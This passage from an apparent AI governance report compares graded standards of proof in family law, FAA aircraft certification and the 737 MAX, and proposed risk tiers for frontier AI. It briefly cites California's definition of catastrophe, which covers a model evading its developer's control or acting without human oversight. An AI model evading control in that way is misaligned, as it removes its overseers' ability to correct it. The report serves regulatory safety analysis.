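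The UK Supreme Court confirmed the rule in 2009, the year it replaced the House of Lords as the highest court. But the single standard applies only within civil law. According to the Law Gazette's report of another 2008 case, about the release of a life prisoner, the common law recognises two standards, one for most civil cases and one for crime. A man can therefore be acquitted of rape and still lose a care case about the same events.

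### Future harm has a different threshold

The single standard applies to past facts, but for future harm English courts use a threshold that depends on the stakes. In *In re H*, Lord Nicholls interpreted "likely to suffer" as a real possibility, one that a court could not sensibly ignore given "the nature and gravity of the feared harm". The UK Supreme Court's *In the matter of B (a Child)* (2013) confirmed this reading and approved an earlier remark by Hale that "a comparatively small risk of really serious harm can justify action".

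The 2013 case shows how the two rules work together. The parents of a small girl had a warm relationship with her and had never had the chance to harm her, because the council took her into care at birth. The judge found as facts that the mother had a psychiatric disorder that led her to invent symptoms, and that both parents had repeatedly deceived professionals. From those facts he predicted that they would not cooperate with the monitoring needed to keep the girl safe. The Supreme Court let the care order stand, although the plan was adoption and nobody had proved that harm was more likely than not.

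Most classifications of AI models are predictions about risk, such as whether a model would enable a serious attack after release. English family law provides a precedent for applying a graded standard of proof to such predictions. A regulator could still apply one standard in every domain to questions of fact, such as whether a model broke into a simulated network.

The two steps can also turn a small change in the evidence into a large change in the estimated risk, a drawback that AI regulators need not accept. Suppose that the younger children in a family face a 60% chance of harm if past abuse happened and a 1% chance if it did not. If the probability of past abuse is 45%, their overall risk is about 28%, and if it is 55%, about 33%. A court that treats the abuse as either proved or non-existent would put the risk at 1% in the first case and 60% in the second.

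Lord Browne-Wilkinson, who also dissented in *In re H*, illustrated the point with air-raid warnings. Officials in 1940 with five unconfirmed sightings of enemy aircraft would have been right to sound the alarm even if no single sighting was more likely than not to be correct. If each sighting had an independent 30% chance of being correct, there would be an 83% chance that at least one was. Lord Hoffmann accepted in *In re B* that such reasoning might be prudent for air raids, but the Lords had decided against it for care orders.

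Officials who judge an AI model are much more like the air-raid officials, because they can restrict a model without accusing anyone, as with a quarantine. Several inconclusive tests can together justify a precaution, as long as they don't all share the same flaw.

### Three standards in the United States

American courts do vary the standard of proof with the harm a wrong decision would cause. They require a "preponderance of the evidence" in most civil cases, "clear and convincing evidence" in some more serious ones, and proof "beyond a reasonable doubt" in criminal trials.

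In *Addington v. Texas* (1979), the US Supreme Court had to choose a standard of proof for confining a mentally ill man to a hospital indefinitely. It held that a preponderance of the evidence was too low, because a mistake would harm the patient far more than it would harm the state. It also declined to require proof beyond a reasonable doubt, because psychiatric diagnosis is so uncertain that the state might never meet that standard, even for people who urgently needed treatment. AI regulators would likewise have to weigh both how bad an error would be and what evidence can establish, in domains where nobody can rule out a capability with high confidence.

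*Santosky v. Kramer* (1982) concerned families like those in the English cases. New York let its courts end parents' rights permanently on a preponderance of the evidence. The Supreme Court, by five votes to four, required clear and convincing evidence instead. The majority thought that wrongly ending parents' rights was worse than wrongly refusing to end them, because a refusal would usually leave the child in an uneasy but unchanged position. The dissenters replied that the child's interest in a stable home mattered as much as the parents' interest, so neither side should bear more of the risk of error.

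The dissent in *Santosky* is very close to Baroness Hale's reasoning. The two courts disagreed mainly about how harmful each kind of error is, and both treated that harm as relevant. The cases differ in that an English care order can be reversed, while an American termination was final. But the 2013 English case applied the ordinary civil standard to facts in proceedings leading to an adoption, which is also meant to be permanent.

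The American system also avoids some of the uncertainty that worried Lord Nicholls. He was considering a standard that would vary with each allegation, whereas the US Supreme Court sets one standard for a whole class of proceedings. In *Santosky*, the Court stressed that the parties must know the standard from the outset. An AI regulator could likewise set a standard for each risk domain before any developer tests a model.

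Fixed classes do invite disputes about labels. The British government introduced anti-social behaviour orders, which restricted what people could do and where they could go, as civil orders, which implied the lower standard of proof. In 2002 the House of Lords agreed that the proceedings were civil but required magistrates to apply the criminal standard. The judges kept the label from reducing the proof required, much as the bank regulators' surcharge keeps a change of category from reducing a bank's capital.

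### Kaplow's argument from behaviour

Louis Kaplow, a Harvard professor of law and economics, argued in *Burden of Proof* (2012) that courts should consider how the threshold for liability affects what people do before anyone sues. A lower threshold deters more harmful acts but also discourages useful acts that a court might mistake for harmful ones. The best threshold balances these two effects, and there is no reason to expect it to be 50%.

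Suppose that lowering the threshold from 50% to 40% in some field would prevent ten harmful acts, each doing a net harm to society of 50, and discourage 100 useful acts worth 3 each. Society would gain 500 and lose 300, so on Kaplow's reasoning the court should lower the threshold, even though most of the people it newly held liable would have done nothing wrong. If the useful acts were worth 6 each, the loss would be 600 and the change would be a mistake.

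Critics reply that judges could not run such a system. A judge hears one dispute and has no data on how many people are considering similar acts or how they would react. Leggatt's account of the civil standard also suggests that if a litigant has a right to keep their money unless the claim against them is true, a court should not take that money on weaker evidence to influence how other people behave.

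Both objections are somewhat weaker for AI. A regulator makes rules in advance for a small number of companies, expects them to respond, and can ask them for data. Developers also have no right to release a model that would be comparable to a defendant's right to keep property. The lack of data is still a serious problem, because nobody has measured how developers react to stricter standards. They might invest in better tests, but they might also withhold useful models or avoid looking for dangerous abilities.

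### Do people apply graded standards differently?

Having several standards of proof is worthwhile only if decision-makers apply them differently. The US Supreme Court admitted in *Addington* that the differences might be largely academic for jurors, and noted that there was no directly relevant research.

*Legal vs. Quantified Definitions of Standards of Proof* (1985), by Dorothy Kagehiro and Clark Stanton, reports two experiments in which mock jurors decided civil cases under one of the three American standards. Some jurors received the standard in its usual legal wording, while others received it as a required certainty of 51%, 71% or 91%. Jurors given numbers found for the claimant less often as the standard became stricter, but the legal wording did not have its intended effect on verdicts. Kagehiro reviewed this and related work in 1990 and again favoured numerical definitions.

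Judges also differ over what the words mean. In *United States v. Fatico* (1978), a federal court in New York reported a survey of its own judges, whose estimates of the probability required for proof "beyond a reasonable doubt" ranged from 76% to 95%.

Mock jurors see a short version of one case and get no practice, so specialists at a regulator might learn to apply verbal standards more consistently. Still, the results suggest that people may struggle to distinguish phrases such as "strong argument" and "very high evidentiary standards", which Anthropic uses for different risks. If people can't reliably tell three legal phrases apart, using the single word "acceptable" for all four of the EU Code's risks won't make officials equally demanding about each either.

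Leggatt argues that a judge who puts the probability of a past event at 55% is usually making a subjective impression look more precise than it is. Some quantities in AI testing have a firmer basis, such as the success rate that a series of failed attempts rules out. A regulator could require tests to rule out different success rates in different domains and leave the overall probability of danger to judgement.

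### Who holds the evidence

A civil court hears two opposing parties, each with a reason to produce evidence and challenge the other's. In care cases, the children also have a representative. When a developer classifies its own model, the people an attack might harm are absent, and the developer designs the tests, holds most of the results and profits from a favourable classification. An English judge can rely on the parties to find much of the contrary evidence, but an AI regulator who relied on the developer in this way would often receive none.

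Leggatt argues that the main purpose of the burden of proof is to deal with inadequate evidence, and that the party who needs a finding should have to bring enough evidence to support it. In his example, a blue bus runs down a pedestrian in a town where the defendant operates 80% of the blue buses. About two thirds of his audience thought that this figure alone proved the pedestrian's claim. Leggatt disagreed because it left out too much relevant information, such as routes and timetables. A developer who showed only that 80% of comparable models had proved harmless would likewise have too little evidence to prove that its own model was harmless.

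Leggatt also describes a case that shows why a regulator should not apply a more-likely-than-not test to each step of a risk separately. A baby's oxygen supply might have been switched off, and if so, either the mother or a student nurse had done it. For illustration, the judge, Nicholas Mostyn, put the chance that the supply was switched off at 55% and the chance that the nurse did it, if it was, at 60%. Each step passes the test, but the chance that the nurse switched off the supply is 33%.

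With AI, the opposite error can occur. If a model has a 60% chance of producing a workable plan for a biological attack, and an attacker who has the plan has a 40% chance of carrying it out, the second step fails the test and the regulator would dismiss the risk. Yet the combined probability is 24%, far higher than any regulator would tolerate for a biological attack.

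## Aircraft certification and the 737 MAX: proof graded by severity

Aircraft regulators limit the combined probability of all the steps that lead to an accident, and they set lower limits for worse accidents. This graded standard is the strongest working alternative to a single standard for all risks. Its best-known failure is the Boeing 737 MAX. Two of these planes crashed within five months in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people.

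### One table for every system

A manufacturer seeking approval for an airliner lists the ways each system could fail and assigns each failure to a severity class. The class determines how often the failure is allowed to happen. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), sets out the classes in a table, simplified here.

| Class | Typical effect | Highest acceptable probability per flight hour |
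|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | No limit |
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins; discomfort | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Much smaller safety margins; possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | About 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, normally with loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion |

Regulators derived the last figure from the accident record. Airliners had been having about one serious accident per million flight hours, and failures of aircraft systems caused roughly a tenth of them. Regulators therefore allowed a new aircraft no more than one such accident per 10 million hours. They assumed each aircraft had about a hundred possible catastrophic failures and divided the allowance equally among them, which limited each to one per billion hours.

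The classes are easy to understand even though their limits differ by a factor of a million. An official who sees that one failure is "major" and another "hazardous" knows what each must satisfy without being an expert in brakes or navigation. Because the class depends on the effect of a failure, a manufacturer can't get a looser limit by describing a brake problem as a navigation problem, only by persuading the regulator that the effect would be milder.

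The table sets limits on risk, but the FAA also requires stronger proof for more severe failures. A manufacturer doesn't have to calculate a probability for a minor failure. For a catastrophic one, the manufacturer must generally justify its assumptions, data and methods as well as calculate a probability. With narrow exceptions, no single failure may cause a catastrophe, however improbable that failure is. The FAA asks for "convincing evidence" and doesn't specify a percentage level of confidence.

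Nobody could test a one-in-a-billion limit directly. Showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below that limit would take about 3 billion hours without a failure, or a thousand years for a thousand aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year. Engineers instead calculate the rate from the failure rates of parts. If two independent sensors each fail once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. This calculation doesn't hold if one cause, such as ice, can disable both sensors, so manufacturers must also look for shared causes of failure.

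### Grading software by the work behind it

Software doesn't wear out, so it has no comparable failure rate. It fails because someone made a mistake in the requirements or the code, and complex systems have too many possible states to test. The FAA therefore ties the rigour of the development process to how severe a malfunction would be.

DO-178, the software standard that the FAA recognises, has five levels, from E, for software that can't affect safety, to A, for software whose failure could be catastrophic. Higher levels add verification objectives and require people other than the programmer to do more of the checking. Suppose a program takes an action if the flaps are up and the nose is too high. At level C, for major failures, the tests must run every instruction, so one test with both conditions true is enough. Level B, for hazardous failures, adds a test in which the program decides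 not to act. Level A requires at least three tests, to show that each condition can change the decision on its own.

AI regulators could grade evidence this way without estimating a probability. Every developer would follow the same basic procedure. In domains where the possible harms are worse, developers would take extra steps, such as spending longer trying to draw out a model's abilities or bringing in a second external evaluator.

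### How Boeing classified MCAS

The 737 MAX's engines were larger than its predecessor's and tended to push the nose up further when it was already high. Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to bring the nose down. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time to measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. On both flights that crashed, a false reading made MCAS push the nose down repeatedly.

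Boeing had considered the possibility that MCAS would activate when it shouldn't. The NTSB, the US accident investigator, found in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) that Boeing had classified this failure as major in normal flight. Boeing therefore had to meet only the requirements for a major failure. A catastrophic classification would have required it to show a probability of one in a billion and to rule out an accident from a single fault.

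The classification depended on pilots reacting correctly. Boeing tested this in a simulator by moving the stabiliser directly, without simulating the false sensor reading that could cause the movement. On the flights that crashed, the false reading also set off airspeed and altitude warnings and a stall warning that shook the control column. The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several simultaneous alerts would affect the pilots, although its assumptions were consistent with FAA guidance.

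Boeing also assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds, taking one to notice the problem and three to react. MCAS moved the stabiliser 0.27 degrees a second, or little more than one degree in that time. JATR's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), a review by experts from NASA, the FAA and nine other aviation authorities, found no studies supporting the FAA's guidance on these reaction times. The three-second figure dated from decades earlier, when crews watched the autopilot constantly.

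A manufacturer can accept a strict severity class for a failure and still weaken the requirement that comes with it. Boeing classified another MCAS failure condition as hazardous, which limited its probability to 1 in 10 million. To meet that limit, Boeing multiplied the probability of a system failure by 1 in 1,000, the assumed chance that the aircraft would be in the relevant part of its operating range. The system itself could then have a failure probability as high as about 1 in 10,000. JATR thought the 1-in-1,000 figure was meant for choosing flight tests, not for this calculation.

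### The expansion in 2016

Boeing first designed MCAS for tight turns at high speed. In March 2016 it extended the system to low speeds, because the aircraft did not behave acceptably as it approached a stall. According to the NTSB, pilots evaluated the change in a simulator and Boeing kept the same hazard classification.

Boeing did not update the written safety assessment either, because it considered high speed the critical case. JATR saw no documented risk, failure or safety analysis of any software version after the one designed only for high speed. Boeing certified the aircraft with a version two revisions after that one.

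A new analysis seemed unnecessary because Boeing assumed that the crew would correct the aircraft's balance after each MCAS activation, so repeated activations would be no worse than one. On the Lion Air flight, the first to crash, MCAS activated more than 20 times, and the crew did not fully counter the last few activations.

Boeing had also analysed only the worst combination of sensor faults, in which one sensor failed completely and the other gave a false reading. It had already rated that combination catastrophic, so adding MCAS could not raise the rating, and Boeing did not revise the analysis. It never examined the effects of a single false reading, which was more likely and caused both crashes. AI developers could make the same mistake if they tested only the most extreme misuse of a model.

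### Error, pressure and concealment

The NTSB identified errors in Boeing's assumptions about pilots. Its report did not address commercial pressure or concealment.

JATR found errors and signs of "undue pressure" on Boeing employees who did certification work on the FAA's behalf. About 1,500 people worked in that part of Boeing, while the FAA office that supervised them had 45. The FAA at first kept approval of MCAS-related safety documents for itself but later delegated it to Boeing. JATR attributed the FAA's poor understanding of MCAS to this limited involvement and to descriptions scattered across many documents, some of which Boeing had not updated.

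The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the committee's Democratic staff, found errors, pressure and withheld information. In 2013, Boeing employees planned to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to Speed Trim, an existing function. They warned in their notes that presenting it as new might have a "greater certification and training impact". A Boeing employee authorised to act for the FAA approved the plan.

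The committee staff also described a 2012 simulator test in which a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS and found the result "catastrophic". This was direct evidence that "major" might be the wrong class. Boeing cited the result repeatedly in internal documents but never gave it to the FAA, because no rule specifically required it to.

Even so, the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure wrote that it was "difficult to know" whether Boeing had meant to deceive. Boeing had given the FAA some documents that described MCAS as new. In a settlement with the US Justice Department in January 2021, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. A jury later acquitted the only pilot who stood trial.

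### Whether a single standard would have caught the fault

A lenient uniform standard would not have helped. If every failure had to meet only the limit for major failures, MCAS would have faced the same demands it did, and the rules for engines and flight controls would have been weaker.

A uniform standard at the catastrophic level might have caught the fault. If the standard had required that no single failure of any kind could lead to an accident, Boeing could not have relied on one sensor. The FAA (2022) listed that reliance among the safety issues in the original design, along with repeated MCAS commands and how far MCAS could move the stabiliser. But the same standard would have applied to reading lights and passenger entertainment, for which the FAA normally accepts a simple check that a fault can't affect anything important.

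The strict probability limit alone might not have been enough. Suppose a sensor gives a false reading once in 100,000 flight hours. If the calculation assumes that pilots always recover, the probability of an accident is zero, which satisfies any limit. Without that assumption, Boeing would have had to show that crews fail to recover from at most one in 10,000 false readings to meet the one-in-a-billion limit. The investigators described three flights on which crews faced a false reading, and two of them crashed. On the third, the Lion Air aircraft's last flight before its crash, the crew had help from an off-duty pilot in the cockpit.

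Checking the classification would have been a more direct remedy. JATR members recommended that the FAA examine every major hazard that is controlled mainly by crew action, to see whether it could be catastrophic. They also wanted manufacturers to report any change in a system's function as early as possible, whatever its preliminary class. Either rule would have covered MCAS without requiring stricter proof for reading lights.

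The bank rule that removes any benefit from switching classes would have been less useful here, because Boeing never moved MCAS to a lighter class but kept it in the same one as the system became more dangerous. AI regulators would also need to require developers to reconsider a model's risk tier whenever they give it new tools, new users or more freedom to act.

The rules for modified aircraft made the problem worse. Boeing had to reassess only the parts it had changed and the areas those changes affected. The sensor system was unchanged from the previous model, so nobody reassessed it, even though the new software made its errors far more dangerous. The EU Code's exemption for "similarly safe" models could fail in the same way if a developer compared two models' test scores but overlooked a new connection between the newer model and other software.

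None of this shows that grading by severity works badly overall. JATR's chair, Christopher Hart, said that airliners worldwide had averaged one fatal crash per 2.5 to 3 million flights over five years. Better training, maintenance and air traffic control also contributed to that record, but an industry with a poor certification system could hardly have achieved it.

### California's measure of catastrophe

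California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act applies one measure of severity to several AI risks. As passed in 2025, it defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. The incident must involve one of three things:

- the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
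- without meaningful human oversight, the model carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- the model evades the control of its developer or user.

Manipulation is not on the list. Persuading millions of voters of something false would not alone count as a catastrophe under the law, even if a model did it. Fraud that a model committed on its own might qualify under theft, but only if one incident caused more than $1 billion in losses.

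The definition is like an aviation table with one severity class and no probability column. A developer cannot tell from the word "material" whether a 1% chance of such an incident is acceptable, or how strong the evidence must be that the chance is lower.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* applies a similar measure to manipulation, but the company has no settled way to assess that risk, so using a common unit doesn't make the estimates comparable.

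A single top class also suits aircraft better than AI. An airliner crash seldom kills more than a few hundred people, whereas an engineered pandemic could kill millions. An attack that killed 5 million people would be 100,000 times as deadly as one that killed 50, and California's definition puts both in the same class. A common scale for AI would need more classes at the top, each with a lower permitted probability than the class below it.

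### From risk thresholds to risk tiers

In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung proposed that developers state directly how much risk is too much. For example, a developer might rule out any model that raises the chance of criminals causing a given amount of damage by more than a set number of percentage points. Because risk estimates were unreliable, they recommended using these limits mainly to set capability thresholds, and basing decisions on those thresholds.

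In *Risk Tiers*, Caputo, Campos and colleagues (2025) reported on a meeting of experts from government, industry, universities and civil society. They proposed tiers based on expected harm, each with safeguards chosen in advance. In their example, an 85% chance of minor harm or a 1% chance of serious harm might be acceptable, but a 95% chance of minor harm or a 5% chance of serious harm might not be. Under their proposal, a developer should not release a system if safeguards could not bring it down to an acceptable tier.

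Caputo and colleagues thought cybersecurity was the best candidate for numerical estimates because the field has long experience of managing risk, organisations already report many incidents, and AI would probably cause small losses by attacking weak systems before it could cause large ones by attacking strong systems. They thought that loss of control was hard to estimate because its possible outcomes vary so much, and that damage to the information environment might never fit a numerical scale.

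Later work has not produced a common scale. The EU Code does not set one, and Anterola and colleagues tried to in 2026 but got stuck on biology. Developers can therefore use numbers most easily for cyber risks, although biological weapons could do more harm.

### When nobody can estimate the probability

The main objection to a common risk scale is that nobody can yet estimate most of these probabilities well. If an estimate ranges from one in a hundred to one in a million, the same model could fall in almost any tier. A developer could choose a favourable figure from that range and present a guess as a measurement.

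Caputo and colleagues replied that developers should use numbers where they can and systematic scenarios where the margins of error are too large. The most serious tier would correspond to a full scenario, such as a successful attack, and lower tiers to parts of it. If even scenarios were impossible, developers would fall back on capability thresholds. This is workable, but an official would again have to compare different kinds of evidence, which a common scale was supposed to avoid.

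Another reply is that a scale can be coarse and still be useful. The upper classes in the aviation table are a hundredfold apart, and the FAA may accept a result up to three times over the limit for hazardous and catastrophic failures. A tenfold range, like Anterola and colleagues' for cyber losses, could fit within one of these classes, or it could cross a boundary. A 10,000-fold range would always span more than one class.

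A regulator could also require the upper end of an estimate, rather than its middle, to fall below the limit. If the limit were a 1-in-10,000 chance of catastrophe a year, a cyber risk with an estimated range of 1 in a million to 1 in 30,000 would pass. A biological risk with a range of 1 in 100 million to 1 in 1,000 would fail, even if its best estimate were lower than the cyber risk's. The same rule would therefore require more evidence for risks that are less well understood. If applied strictly, though, it might block every advanced model in domains where nobody can narrow the range.

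Aviation also has risks without usable probabilities, and regulators have handled them in two ways. The FAA cannot estimate the probability of the many situations that might force an evacuation, so it exempts some emergency equipment from the probability limits and instead requires particular design features or reliability tests. It also considers the probability of crew error infeasible to calculate, but in this case it lets manufacturers assume the crew will respond correctly if the warnings are recognisable and the workload is reasonable.

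The second approach failed on the 737 MAX because Boeing treated an unmeasured step as almost certain to succeed. The first approach is a better model for AI. If a developer can't estimate how likely a model is to help with a biological attack, a regulator could require specific safeguards and tests of them. The regulator should not let the developer assume that attackers will fail or that staff will notice misuse in time.

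### How much testing to require

A regulator also has to decide which tests are worth their cost. Irregular's *The Science and Practice of Proportionality in AI Risk Evaluations* summarises a policy paper in *Science*, co-written by the company's chief executive, that proposes a three-step test for requiring an evaluation:

1. It must be suitable, which means that it provides meaningful information about the risk.
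2. It must be necessary, which means that no less burdensome evaluation would be equally effective.
3. It must be balanced, which means that the information is worth the cost to the developer, including computing power, staff effort and delays.

Recital 3 of the EU Code calls for proportionate scrutiny, and these steps are one way to apply that idea to individual tests. A long laboratory trial of novices might suit biological risk, but it would be unnecessary if a quick knowledge test predicted the same result.

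The last step is a reason to require different amounts of evidence in different domains. With the illustrative figures from the start of the report, a test that catches 90% of dangerous models and passes 90% of safe ones would reduce the expected loss in biology from 9.5 to 5.95, so it would be worth up to 3.55 units. In manipulation, it would reduce the expected loss from 4 to 1.2, so it would be worth up to 2.8. If the test cost 3 units, a regulator should require it for biology but not for manipulation.

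The two values are close even though a missed danger does 50 times as much harm in biology. The regulator would restrict the biology model even without the test, so the test helps only by allowing safe models through. Severe harm therefore justifies restricting a model on weak evidence more clearly than it justifies an expensive test.
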